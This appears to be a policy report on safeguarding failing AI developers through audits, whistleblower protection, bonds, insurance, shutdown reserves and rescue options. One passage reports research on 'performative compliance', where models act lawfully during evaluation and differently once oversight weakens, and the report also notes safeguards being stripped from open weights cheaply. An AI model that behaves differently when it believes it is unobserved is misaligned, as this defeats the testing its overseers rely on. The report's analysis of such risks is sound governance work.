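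A model that refuses illegal requests is attractive for a failing developer because it would still be there after employees resign or are laid off. If an executive and one engineer tried to use it to break into other companies, it could refuse, as employees might have done when the staff was larger. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that an AI agent that treated the law as binding in itself would comply even without the threat of punishment, which would be valuable in a company that has stopped worrying about fines.

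Anthropic has gone some way towards this in the document it calls a constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". But *Claude's constitution* covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Another article in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler's power and that this one does not set out to do so. Anthropic can also rewrite the document. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend, because nobody yet knows what it should contain. That is reasonable for a healthy company, but a rule that Anthropic can easily amend would offer little protection if its leaders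 wanted to break it.

A law-abiding model would not prevent the sale of its own weights or of a database of private chats, because copying a file does not require running the model. The buyer or the developer could also train the refusals out of the model. Planned Obsolescence therefore proposes combining law-abiding models with internal controls that would make it hard for a chief executive to retrain one secretly. In practice this would mean that an outsider must approve new training as well as copying.

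It is also hard to tell whether a model will obey the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", where a model behaves lawfully during tests but differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being evaluated. Oversight weakens when a company dismisses its safety staff. She recommends tests to catch the difference, with monitoring after release, but a failing company would be tempted to cut that monitoring too.

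Hernandez Delgado's other main objection is that the law is a poor target. A model that follows the law's exact wording may find a loophole, while one that follows its purpose has to make the moral judgements that the proposal was meant to avoid. Laws also differ between countries. These problems seem less serious for the narrow core of criminal law that the Lawfare article proposes, since breaking into a stranger's network to demand a ransom is illegal almost everywhere. They are harder to avoid in a sale of user data, which could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

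Even a model that could apply the law perfectly would depend on the information it was given. An executive could claim that another company had agreed to a security test, and the model might be unable to verify this. If it refused whenever permission was uncertain, it would also block much of the legitimate security work that customers pay for. For the most dangerous tasks, the developer could require proof that the network's owner had given permission, and an outside keyholder could check that proof before the model started.

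## Auditing a developer under financial stress

Managers can keep access controls on paper but stop applying them, so someone independent of the managers has to check. An auditor can establish specific facts, such as who paid the company last month or whether a former employee's account copied a file in April. Showing that nothing improper happened is much harder, because a careful executive would arrange a secret sale to leave few records inside the company. Auditors of a failing developer therefore need records that its managers do not control.

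### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues has the most detailed plan for outside audits of AI developers. It defines auditing as using non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The table lists the paper's four assurance levels, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can miss |
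|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Obvious dangers, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Computing records, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, rules that staff ignore | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
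| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the weights and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

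Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if somebody invested heavily in the methods.

Auditing a failing company is difficult because the lower audit levels depend on the company's honesty. At level 1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and at level 2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying. The paper suggests higher levels for companies with strong incentives to cut corners, such as a developer with six weeks of cash, but those levels are not ready. The practical choice is a level 2 audit with extra checks for fraud. It could include some features of level 4 that need no new technology, such as surprise visits and rewards for informants.

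An audit can also give a false picture of a company even when its findings about the systems it examined are accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who finds the main public product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as a custom model running in a customer's own data centre. Similarly, an auditor who tested only a developer's public chatbot would miss the sale of unrestricted access to one buyer.

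The paper proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions they were based on change, for example when the company alters a model or its safety settings. For a developer in financial trouble, the collapse of a funding round or the loss of half the security team should also count.

### An auditor inside the company

In an earlier proposal, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that each developer should have a permanent internal audit team to check how well the company manages its risks. The team would report to the board instead of senior management and could receive complaints from whistleblowers. Most listed companies already organise risk management along these lines, and Schuett cites research that links internal audit with better fraud prevention.

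An internal auditor can notice within days that someone has cancelled a test, while an outside firm may arrive months later. But Schuett warns that senior management can capture the internal audit team, and a company making layoffs can dismiss the team unless the board has to agree, as with the head of security.

Developers have taken some steps towards internal audit. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for them to make someone responsible for internal assurance, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to having internal safety teams. Such a team is an internal audit function as Schuett defines it only if it answers to the board and does not run the safeguards it checks.

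### What outside evaluators do now

METR's recent work at Anthropic comes closest to the deeper kind of audit. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

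*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw enough to rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. A developer can evidently share the kind of records an auditor would need to look for a hidden training run. The project's length and access resemble those of a level 2 audit of one narrow question. However, the project was not a search for misconduct, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

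Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it themselves. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to block publication of an earlier review altogether. It made no redactions to that review.

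A failing developer that is allowed to redact its audit report could hide the name of a buyer. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. When the developer is in financial distress, a regulator should always receive the full report, because the board may have approved the sale.

METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Companies give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR compared the public and private versions of a later report and found that the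 public one understated how fast research was accelerating. But Anthropic was thriving and had invited the scrutiny, whereas a company with something to hide could end METR's access.

The White House Accord will make outside auditors more common. On 3 December 2026, its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards.

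The six signatories are also among the richest companies in the industry. Character.AI did not sign, and a smaller developer with a dangerous specialised model would not be covered either. The new auditors could still help prepare for a future crisis by recording how each company normally operates, including where the weights are and who can copy them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to a distress audit, because questions such as whether a payment came from a known customer have definite answers.

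### Checking a distressed developer

The procedure below is a proposal that combines ordinary fraud investigation with the computing checks that Brundage and colleagues describe. Each comparison needs at least one record that management doesn't control, such as a bank statement sent directly by the bank.

| Compare | With | A mismatch could mean | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | Invoices and known customers | A secret sale of access, chats or weights | Payments to a founder's other company |
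| The cloud provider's computing records | The company's declared projects | A hidden training run or customer | Copying weights, which needs almost no computing |
| Accounts that opened weights or exported chats | The payroll | Someone using a former colleague's account | Misuse by a person with valid access |
| New customers | Customers the company once refused | A sale that the company would not have made with more cash | Spoken deals and front companies |
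| Current safeguards | Safeguards before the cash ran low | Weaker filters or unread alerts | A separate version for one buyer |

Suppose the company with $12 million and six weeks left received $3 million last month, but its invoices account for only $2.6 million. The other $400,000 could be a tax refund or a customer paying early. It could also be a deposit from a consultancy that has never used the company's models, in which case the auditor should ask what the consultancy bought. This check would not catch a founder who diverts the money to a private company, so the auditor should also ask founders and senior executives for sworn statements about their other businesses.

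Computing records can reveal unauthorized training of a frontier model, but they can miss break-ins and the copying of weights. Suppose the company rents 1,000 chips, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared projects account for 690,000. The missing 30,000 may only be idle time, and at $2 an hour they are worth $60,000, far too little to train a frontier model. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in during the British network test used about $50 of computing, so the same gap could hide about 1,200 such attempts. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes on a ten-gigabit connection and would not show up in computing records, so the auditor also needs the cloud provider's record of large transfers.

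Comparing accounts with the payroll is simple and becomes more useful as people leave. When most of Character.AI's staff left for Disney, the company had 66 sets of permissions to cancel. If one of those accounts had exported user chats a week after its owner left, it would have been hard to think of an innocent explanation.

Reviewing new contracts takes more judgement. The auditor should ask for every prepaid deal, side agreement and loan secured on the model weights that the company has signed since its runway fell below a year. If the company has accepted a buyer it used to refuse, the auditor should find out who reversed the decision and whether anything about the buyer had changed. To check safeguards, the auditor can repeat old tests, read the record of changed settings, and see whether anyone responded to a sample of 50 recent alerts.

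The auditor should interview departing employees without a manager present, ideally in their last week, because people who are already leaving have less to fear from answering. The auditor should ask everyone the same questions so that the answers can be compared: whether anyone asked them to copy weights, skip a test or turn off logging, and whether they know of a copy of the weights that is missing from the company's list.

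With only six weeks left, there is no time for a normal level 2 audit. The auditor should first copy the logs to a place the company cannot access, then look at large transfers and unexplained payments. Estimating how dangerous the models are can wait, unless a sale is about to close.

### The accountant's warning as a trigger

Financial auditors already must warn about failing companies. In the US, they must consider whether there is "substantial doubt" that a company can keep going for about another year. If management's plans do not remove the doubt, the auditors must say so in their report. This going-concern warning could automatically trigger a safety audit.

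An auditor's warning is attractive because it comes from an outsider who has seen the accounts, but it often comes too late. If a company's financial year ends in December and its main investor pulls out in May, the next annual audit report may be almost a year away. Many private developers never have to publish audited accounts. The warning is also unreliable. In a 2013 research review, Elizabeth Carson and colleagues found that roughly half of failing companies had not received one, and that most companies that did receive one survived the following year.

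False alarms would be tolerable, because a company that recovers has lost only the price of the audit. At $1 million, that is less than four days of losses for the company losing $8 million a month. A more serious drawback is that managers already press auditors not to issue a going-concern warning, which could frighten lenders, and they would press harder if the warning also triggered an investigation. The 12-month runway notice is therefore a better main trigger, with the going-concern warning as a backup in case managers have manipulated the runway figure.

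The two auditors also need the developer's permission to talk to each other, since accountants normally have to keep a client's affairs confidential. The developer should give that permission while it is financially healthy. US securities law offers a model for dealing with a board that ignores a problem. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed company and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

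### Who pays, and findings that come too late

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings about relying on a few large clients. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the developer and staff to wait before moving between auditor and client. Payment should never depend on the audit's result, and from level 3 it should come from someone other than the developer. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10–15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that this limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

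A failing developer may also stop paying its auditor. An auditor with $300,000 of unpaid bills is one of the company's creditors, and may hope that a questionable sale goes through so that it gets paid. If the company files for bankruptcy, the auditor will probably recover only part of the debt and may stop work just when the court needs it. The developer should therefore pay the auditor in advance, as with the keyholders. With a year of cash left, it could place $1.5 million with an independent third party, which would pay the auditor directly and return any remaining money.

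Audits mostly look backwards. An auditor who discovers in March that someone sold the weights in February cannot get them back. The discovery can still lead to a prosecution or stop a second sale, and executives who expect an audit have more reason to fear being caught. To prevent the first sale, the auditor would need to see large transfers and new contracts as they happen and be able to quickly alert whoever can block them.

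### Staff who speak up

Employees may know about a sale that leaves no trace in the accounts. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority to address the problem. But it covers only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out an accountant who spots a strange payment. The law also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, which a sale of private chats would hardly ever cause. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal.

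SB 53 also requires larger developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. This duty, like some others, can lapse when a developer's revenue falls, but its staff remain protected against retaliation.

In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It extends to contractors, shareholders and former employees, and no contract can waive it. It offers little protection to an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco.

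US federal law protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, who report fraud on shareholders. People who report securities violations to the SEC can also earn 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A developer that hid a sale of model weights from its investors might well have broken securities law. If the developer is bankrupt, though, the SEC may collect little, leaving little for a reward. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

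Secrecy agreements can keep people quiet even when the law protects their right to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise. US law stops companies from using such agreements to block reports to the SEC, and lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected crime. These protections don't cover speaking to a private safety auditor, so a developer should give current and former staff written permission to speak to its auditor long before it is in financial trouble.

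Shares discourage employees from speaking up more strongly when the company is more likely to survive. Suppose an engineer's shares will be worth $1 million if the company survives and nothing if it fails, and a scandal would end it. If the chance of survival is 5%, speaking up costs the engineer $50,000 on average. If a rescue deal has a 60% chance of closing next week, speaking up costs $600,000. Staff are therefore likely to talk most freely once they have given up on the company, and to be most guarded just before a deal, when a warning would be most useful. Those who hope the buyer will hire them have another reason to keep quiet.

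Legal protection also helps less when the employer has no money. A court can award lost wages to an engineer fired for speaking up, but the engineer must then join the other creditors to collect them, and can't be reinstated if the job no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower bounties among their level 4 measures. A developer could deposit the money for a bounty with a third party while it is still financially healthy, and the third party would pay only after the auditor had confirmed the report. The bounty would have to exceed $600,000 to persuade the engineer in the week before the rescue.

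## Paying for harm, rescue or an orderly shutdown

A failing developer may no longer have the money to pay auditors, keyholders and informants, compensate its victims, or keep the small team that has to guard its models after everyone else has left. A developer can set this money aside while it is still financially healthy, through insurance, a bond or a trust fund. If it hasn't, the models may go unguarded unless someone with more money pays to guard them.

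### What insurers could cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of about $20 billion, chosen because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Cristian Trout judged in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might survive if their investors put in more money, and xAI was backed by the world's richest man.

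It is now clearer that paying $20 billion would not bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, the largest start-ups, because each has more than $100 billion in cash. The payment would shorten OpenAI's runway by six months at the rate the company expects to burn money in 2027. Trout used valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic, $300 billion for OpenAI and $80 billion for xAI. Anthropic is now worth about $1.4 trillion, OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Most smaller developers still could not pay anything close to $20 billion.

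Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for risky conduct or refusing coverage. Trout expects this to work best for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish a developer whose chatbot often makes mistakes, but they do not reward it for preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. Insurers are less effective at reducing harm when they underprice policies to win business or accept a superficial checklist as proof of safety.

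US nuclear operators already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. A 1975 change in the law had also made them all promise to share the cost of a major accident, but they would pay only after it happened. After Three Mile Island, they set up a joint inspection body and a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. An operator must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspectors' findings affect its premium. Trout points out that operators did not police each other effectively until they had suffered an accident and begun paying in advance. A promise to pay later is worth even less from a failing AI developer, which may no longer exist when the payment is due.

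Trout proposes a law that would make the leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, and would stop them from using an insurer they own themselves. Existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the paper. Trout also acknowledges that insurance has limits, and guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, because they care more about winning the race. That seems right for rich developers, but a small one might take more notice of an insurer, especially if it could not operate without cover.

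Insurance is a poor remedy for deliberate misuse, however. Insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder caused on purpose, and California law supports that refusal. Many liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so they would not help someone hurt a year after the developer closed.

Victims would also need a legal claim. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that developers be liable for all misuse that results from the spread of their weights and causes more than a set level of damage. They noted that removing the safeguards from one openly available model had cost only about $200. Their rule could give victims a claim against a developer that secretly sold its weights, but the claim would be worthless if the developer had nothing left. A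 bond suits this case better because the guarantor pays if the company cannot, and the terms can cover deliberate acts and harm that appears after the company has closed.

### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

The best evidence that such guarantees change behaviour comes from the oil industry. A small producer could pump a well until it was nearly dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that made this harder by requiring every producer to post a bond or similar guarantee. Guarantors set their prices according to a driller's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

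Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months and producers could not change them, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. The figures below come from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Outcome | Before the rule | After it took effect |
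|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry | 10–17% a year | 28% in the first year |
| Largest fifth leaving | 4–7% a year | 7% in the first year |
| Wells abandoned by departing producers | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |
| Breaches of water protection rules, per 1,000 leases | 0.96 a month | 0.73 a month |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells), per 1,000 drilling rigs | 8.2 a month | 2.6 a month |

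The rule changed both who drilled and how they behaved. Many of the smallest producers left, and those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Breaches by large drillers barely changed, as one would expect if they had always been able to pay for their own damage.

Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule, to check whether a wider change in the industry explained the fall in blowouts. The fall was 51% relative to Louisiana, smaller than the 69% in Texas alone but still large. The figures cover the whole state, so they do not show which companies became safer.

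A bond for AI developers could work the same way. A guarantor who doubted that a company would survive would charge it a high price or refuse, which would keep poorly funded companies from holding the most dangerous models. Setting the bond amount would be much harder than it is for wells in Texas. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000–180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Nobody can reliably price the harm from a stolen or secretly sold model. A bond that covers only the cost of guarding the weights and deleting private data would be easier to price.

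Bonds can also hurt the companies that must post them. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil And Gas Operators* (2025) describes M&K Oil, a family company that could not find anyone to sell it a bond and had to deposit the full amount in cash. If a developer with a net outflow of $5 million a month had to deposit $10 million, it would lose two months of runway. A regulator should ask for the deposit just after the developer raises money, not when its cash is running low.

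Many oil bonds have turned out to be too small. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that 84% of the bonds linked to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells in April 2026, up 37% in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. A campaigner quoted in that article blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that across the US, low-earning wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-earning companies, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be sealed.

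A developer could do the same with a dangerous old model by moving it to an affiliate with no money. The rules should therefore make any new owner post its own bond before it receives the weights. Utah has gone some way towards matching bonds to risk. EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that producers there now have to guarantee more if they have more wells at risk of becoming orphaned. For AI, the amount could depend on how dangerous a developer's models are and how much private data it holds.

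### A reserve for closing down

An AI developer could set aside money for an orderly shutdown in advance, as owners of US nuclear reactors do. Reactor owners must guarantee the money to dismantle their plants, typically several hundred million dollars per reactor, and most keep it in a trust that they do not control. They report the balance to the regulator at least every two years. An owner cannot use the trust to pay its staff, and its creditors normally cannot take the money if it goes bankrupt. Most of these funds grew over decades from charges on electricity bills, but an AI model may be out of date within two years, so its developer would have to pay the whole amount at the start. Another reason to pay early is that a bankruptcy court can reverse some transfers that an insolvent company made shortly before filing.

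Character.AI's bankruptcy gives some idea of what it costs to keep a failing developer running until it can be sold. The company was losing $8–9 million a month when it filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October, and the court will consider its sale on 7 and 8 December. At that rate, it would lose roughly $16–18 million over those two months. The court approved the bidding rules only on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the company would have lost about $6 million before the auction could properly begin.

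The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid for the platform includes $24.7 million in cash. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). By then, its losses since filing for bankruptcy could reach $21–24 million, almost as much as the bid's cash, though they will probably be lower because most of the staff have left. Disney is also paying $20 million for a separate licence and some legal claims.

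Most of that money keeps an app running so that someone will buy it. Closing it safely would cost much less. Character.AI spent about $2.5 million a month on staff, or roughly $29,000 per person if it had 86 employees throughout. At that rate, keeping ten people for six months to guard the models and data would cost about $1.7 million. The auditor's deposit suggested earlier adds $1.5 million, and another $1 million might cover storage, lawyers and a way for users to download their chats. The total, $4.2 million, equals about two weeks of the company's losses. It excludes severance pay and debts to suppliers, who would have to claim in the bankruptcy.

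A frontier developer would need far more. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, so two months at that rate would cost about $6.7 billion. It could stop training new models immediately, but businesses and public services would need months to move to another supplier, and someone would have to pay for the data centres until then. If stopping training halved the outflow, six months would still cost $10 billion. OpenAI's weights would also attract more capable thieves and might need guarding for years. The company could set aside $10 billion today, since it has ten times that in cash, but it might not be able to next year if its revenue falls short of expectations.

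### A plan for the last weeks

After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could close without bringing down others. Regulators can reject a plan and restrict a bank that doesn't fix it. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, and later that year they limited Wells Fargo's expansion because its revised plan still fell short.

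A resolution plan for an AI developer could specify:

- who can lock every copy of the weights, and how quickly
- which services must keep running, for how long, and on whose computers
- which models and data a buyer may have, and which the company must delete
- which employees have to stay, and who will pay them
- where the reserve is, and who can spend it

The last four items are partly paperwork, but a regulator could test the first with an unannounced drill. It could check whether the board can lock every copy by that evening without the chief executive.

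Governments may abandon even a good plan in a crisis. Switzerland had prepared one for the failure of Credit Suisse. But when the bank was about to fail in March 2023, the authorities feared using the plan would spread panic, so they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. An AI developer's failure would probably frighten depositors less, but a government worried about losing its national champion could also set its plan aside.

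### Four kinds of rescue

No government has a resolution regime designed for AI developers, so a rescue would have to use general powers or an ordinary business deal. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Rescue | Who controls the weights | Speed | What it encourages beforehand | Has anyone proposed or tried it for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase by a richer company | The buyer | Weeks to months | Keeping the company clean enough to sell | Yes, SpaceX took over xAI |
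| Hiring the staff and licensing the model | Usually both companies | Days to weeks | Founders bargaining for their own jobs | Yes, twice at Character.AI |
| Emergency public loan | The existing managers | Days to months | Borrowing heavily and becoming hard to replace | An OpenAI executive raised loan guarantees, then retreated |
| Temporary public administration | An official administrator | Days, if the law allows it | Hiding trouble to avoid losing control | Schneier and Sanders propose permanent public ownership |

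A purchase is usually the safest of these options for the weights, because the buyer has money, security staff and a reputation to protect. It can also happen fast when officials have prepared for it, as when HSBC bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1 over a weekend in March 2023. Large mergers in the US ordinarily have to wait at least 30 days for competition review, or 15 in a bankruptcy sale. However, the richest buyers are often rivals, and each rescue by a rival leaves fewer companies in control of the strongest models. A rival also has a reason to wait until the company is desperate and the price has fallen.

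Hiring a developer's staff and licensing its model avoids much of that delay, but both companies then hold the weights, and the original developer has lost the people who understood them best. After Google hired its founders, Character.AI considered a sale or new funding at a valuation of around $1 billion, or 33 times its recent revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Its platform has now sold for $24.7 million in cash.

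In its rescue, Disney likewise hired most of the company's remaining staff and bid for a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Rijo reports that Disney also hired the chief executive before the company filed for bankruptcy. An executive with a job waiting at one bidder has a reason to favour that bidder, or to stop worrying about what happens to the rest of the company. Boards could require anyone who hires away a developer's key staff to pay for the developer's shutdown reserve. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its 2024 deal, and less than 0.2% of that would have covered the $4.2 million reserve.

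### Public money

A government can lend money quickly, but a loan normally leaves the same managers in charge of the weights. Managers who expect a loan also have less reason to be careful. Trout identifies two conditions for this problem: a disaster large enough to force the government to act, and an industry the government considers too important to lose. Favourable contracts or free emergency services can have the same effect as a bailout. Trout adds that a disaster could instead provoke a harsh crackdown, and a developer that expects one has less hope of a rescue.

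In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee, and Altman said the company did not want one for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the US had at least five major frontier developers and if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good argument for letting a single developer close, but it is weaker if the failure also threatens lenders and the cloud companies that built data centres for the developer.

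Lending on harsh terms reduces owners' temptation to gamble on a rescue. Before paying anything, the government could cancel the existing shares, replace the managers and put the weights under outside custody. Owners who expect to lose their shares in a rescue may also delay asking for help until it is too late, so the regulator needs early notice that a developer is running out of money.

A government could take charge of a failing AI developer without keeping the company. Britain has special administration regimes that do this for some essential industries, such as water and energy. A court appoints an administrator who must by law put continued service ahead of the usual aim of getting creditors the best price. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, administrators ran it with public loans for about 13 months, until Octopus Energy bought it. Its roughly 1.5 million customers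 kept their supply. For an AI developer, Parliament or Congress could make securing the weights the administrator's first duty and continued service the second.

A government without such a law can sometimes pass one in time. In April 2025 the British Parliament gave ministers power over British Steel in a single day, after they concluded that the company's Chinese owner was about to close its blast furnaces. An emergency law might come too late for an AI developer, because someone could copy its models onto a portable drive while Parliament debated.

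The main objection to public control is that it gives the government a powerful model. Officials could keep it for surveillance or military use, and they may lack the staff to run it safely. Schneier and Sanders's plan would make that control permanent. An administrator whose control ends on a fixed date is less risky, particularly if the administrator cannot unlock the weights without independent keyholders.

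### Keeping the experts employed

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists had skills that hostile governments wanted but earned barely enough to eat. The US, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which in 1994 began paying such scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed about 600 Russian scientists. In a 2005 article in the journal International Security, they reported that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less likely to consider it. The survey didn't track what the scientists went on to do, but it supports the idea that funding civilian research makes weapons scientists less likely to work for hostile governments.

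These programmes also wasted money. A 2007 US government audit of 97 projects under a related scheme found that more than half of the scientists paid did not claim any weapons experience. Some Russian institutes used the grants to recruit younger scientists.

AI engineers usually have good job prospects, as Character.AI's staff did, so a general programme for unemployed engineers would mostly pay people who could find work anyway. The money would do more good if it went to the few employees who can copy the weights or know how to rebuild a dangerous model. A developer could promise them six months' extra pay, due only after an auditor confirms a clean handover. At Character.AI's average cost per employee, this would come to about $3.5 million for 20 people. The developer should sign these agreements while it is healthy, because US bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses for senior insiders.

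### Foreign buyers

A failing developer's highest bidder may be foreign. In the US, a committee of government departments known as CFIUS reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and the president can block a deal or order a buyer to sell. The review can cover access to personal data, which is reportedly why CFIUS pressed the Chinese owner of Grindr, a gay dating app, to sell it in 2019. Bankruptcy does not exempt a sale from review. When the US battery maker A123 went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for most of it but needed CFIUS's approval, and a separate American buyer took the military business.

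CFIUS reviews investments in businesses, so it may not be able to review a deal in which a foreign customer only licenses a copy of the weights. British law is broader, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. For such a deal, the US would have to rely on export controls. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that officials can still act against a particular model if they know about the deal.

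A separate US rule, in force since April 2025, bans the sale of large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries. This includes health data, so the rule may cover chats in which users discuss their illnesses.

It can be difficult to tell who a buyer is. The company that won Character.AI's platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed only in November 2026. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is wholly owned by a venture fund that a New York investment firm manages. New companies of this kind are normal in takeovers, and nothing suggests that this one hides a foreign owner. But a hostile government could set one up just as easily, so reviewers need to know who invested in the fund as well as who manages it.

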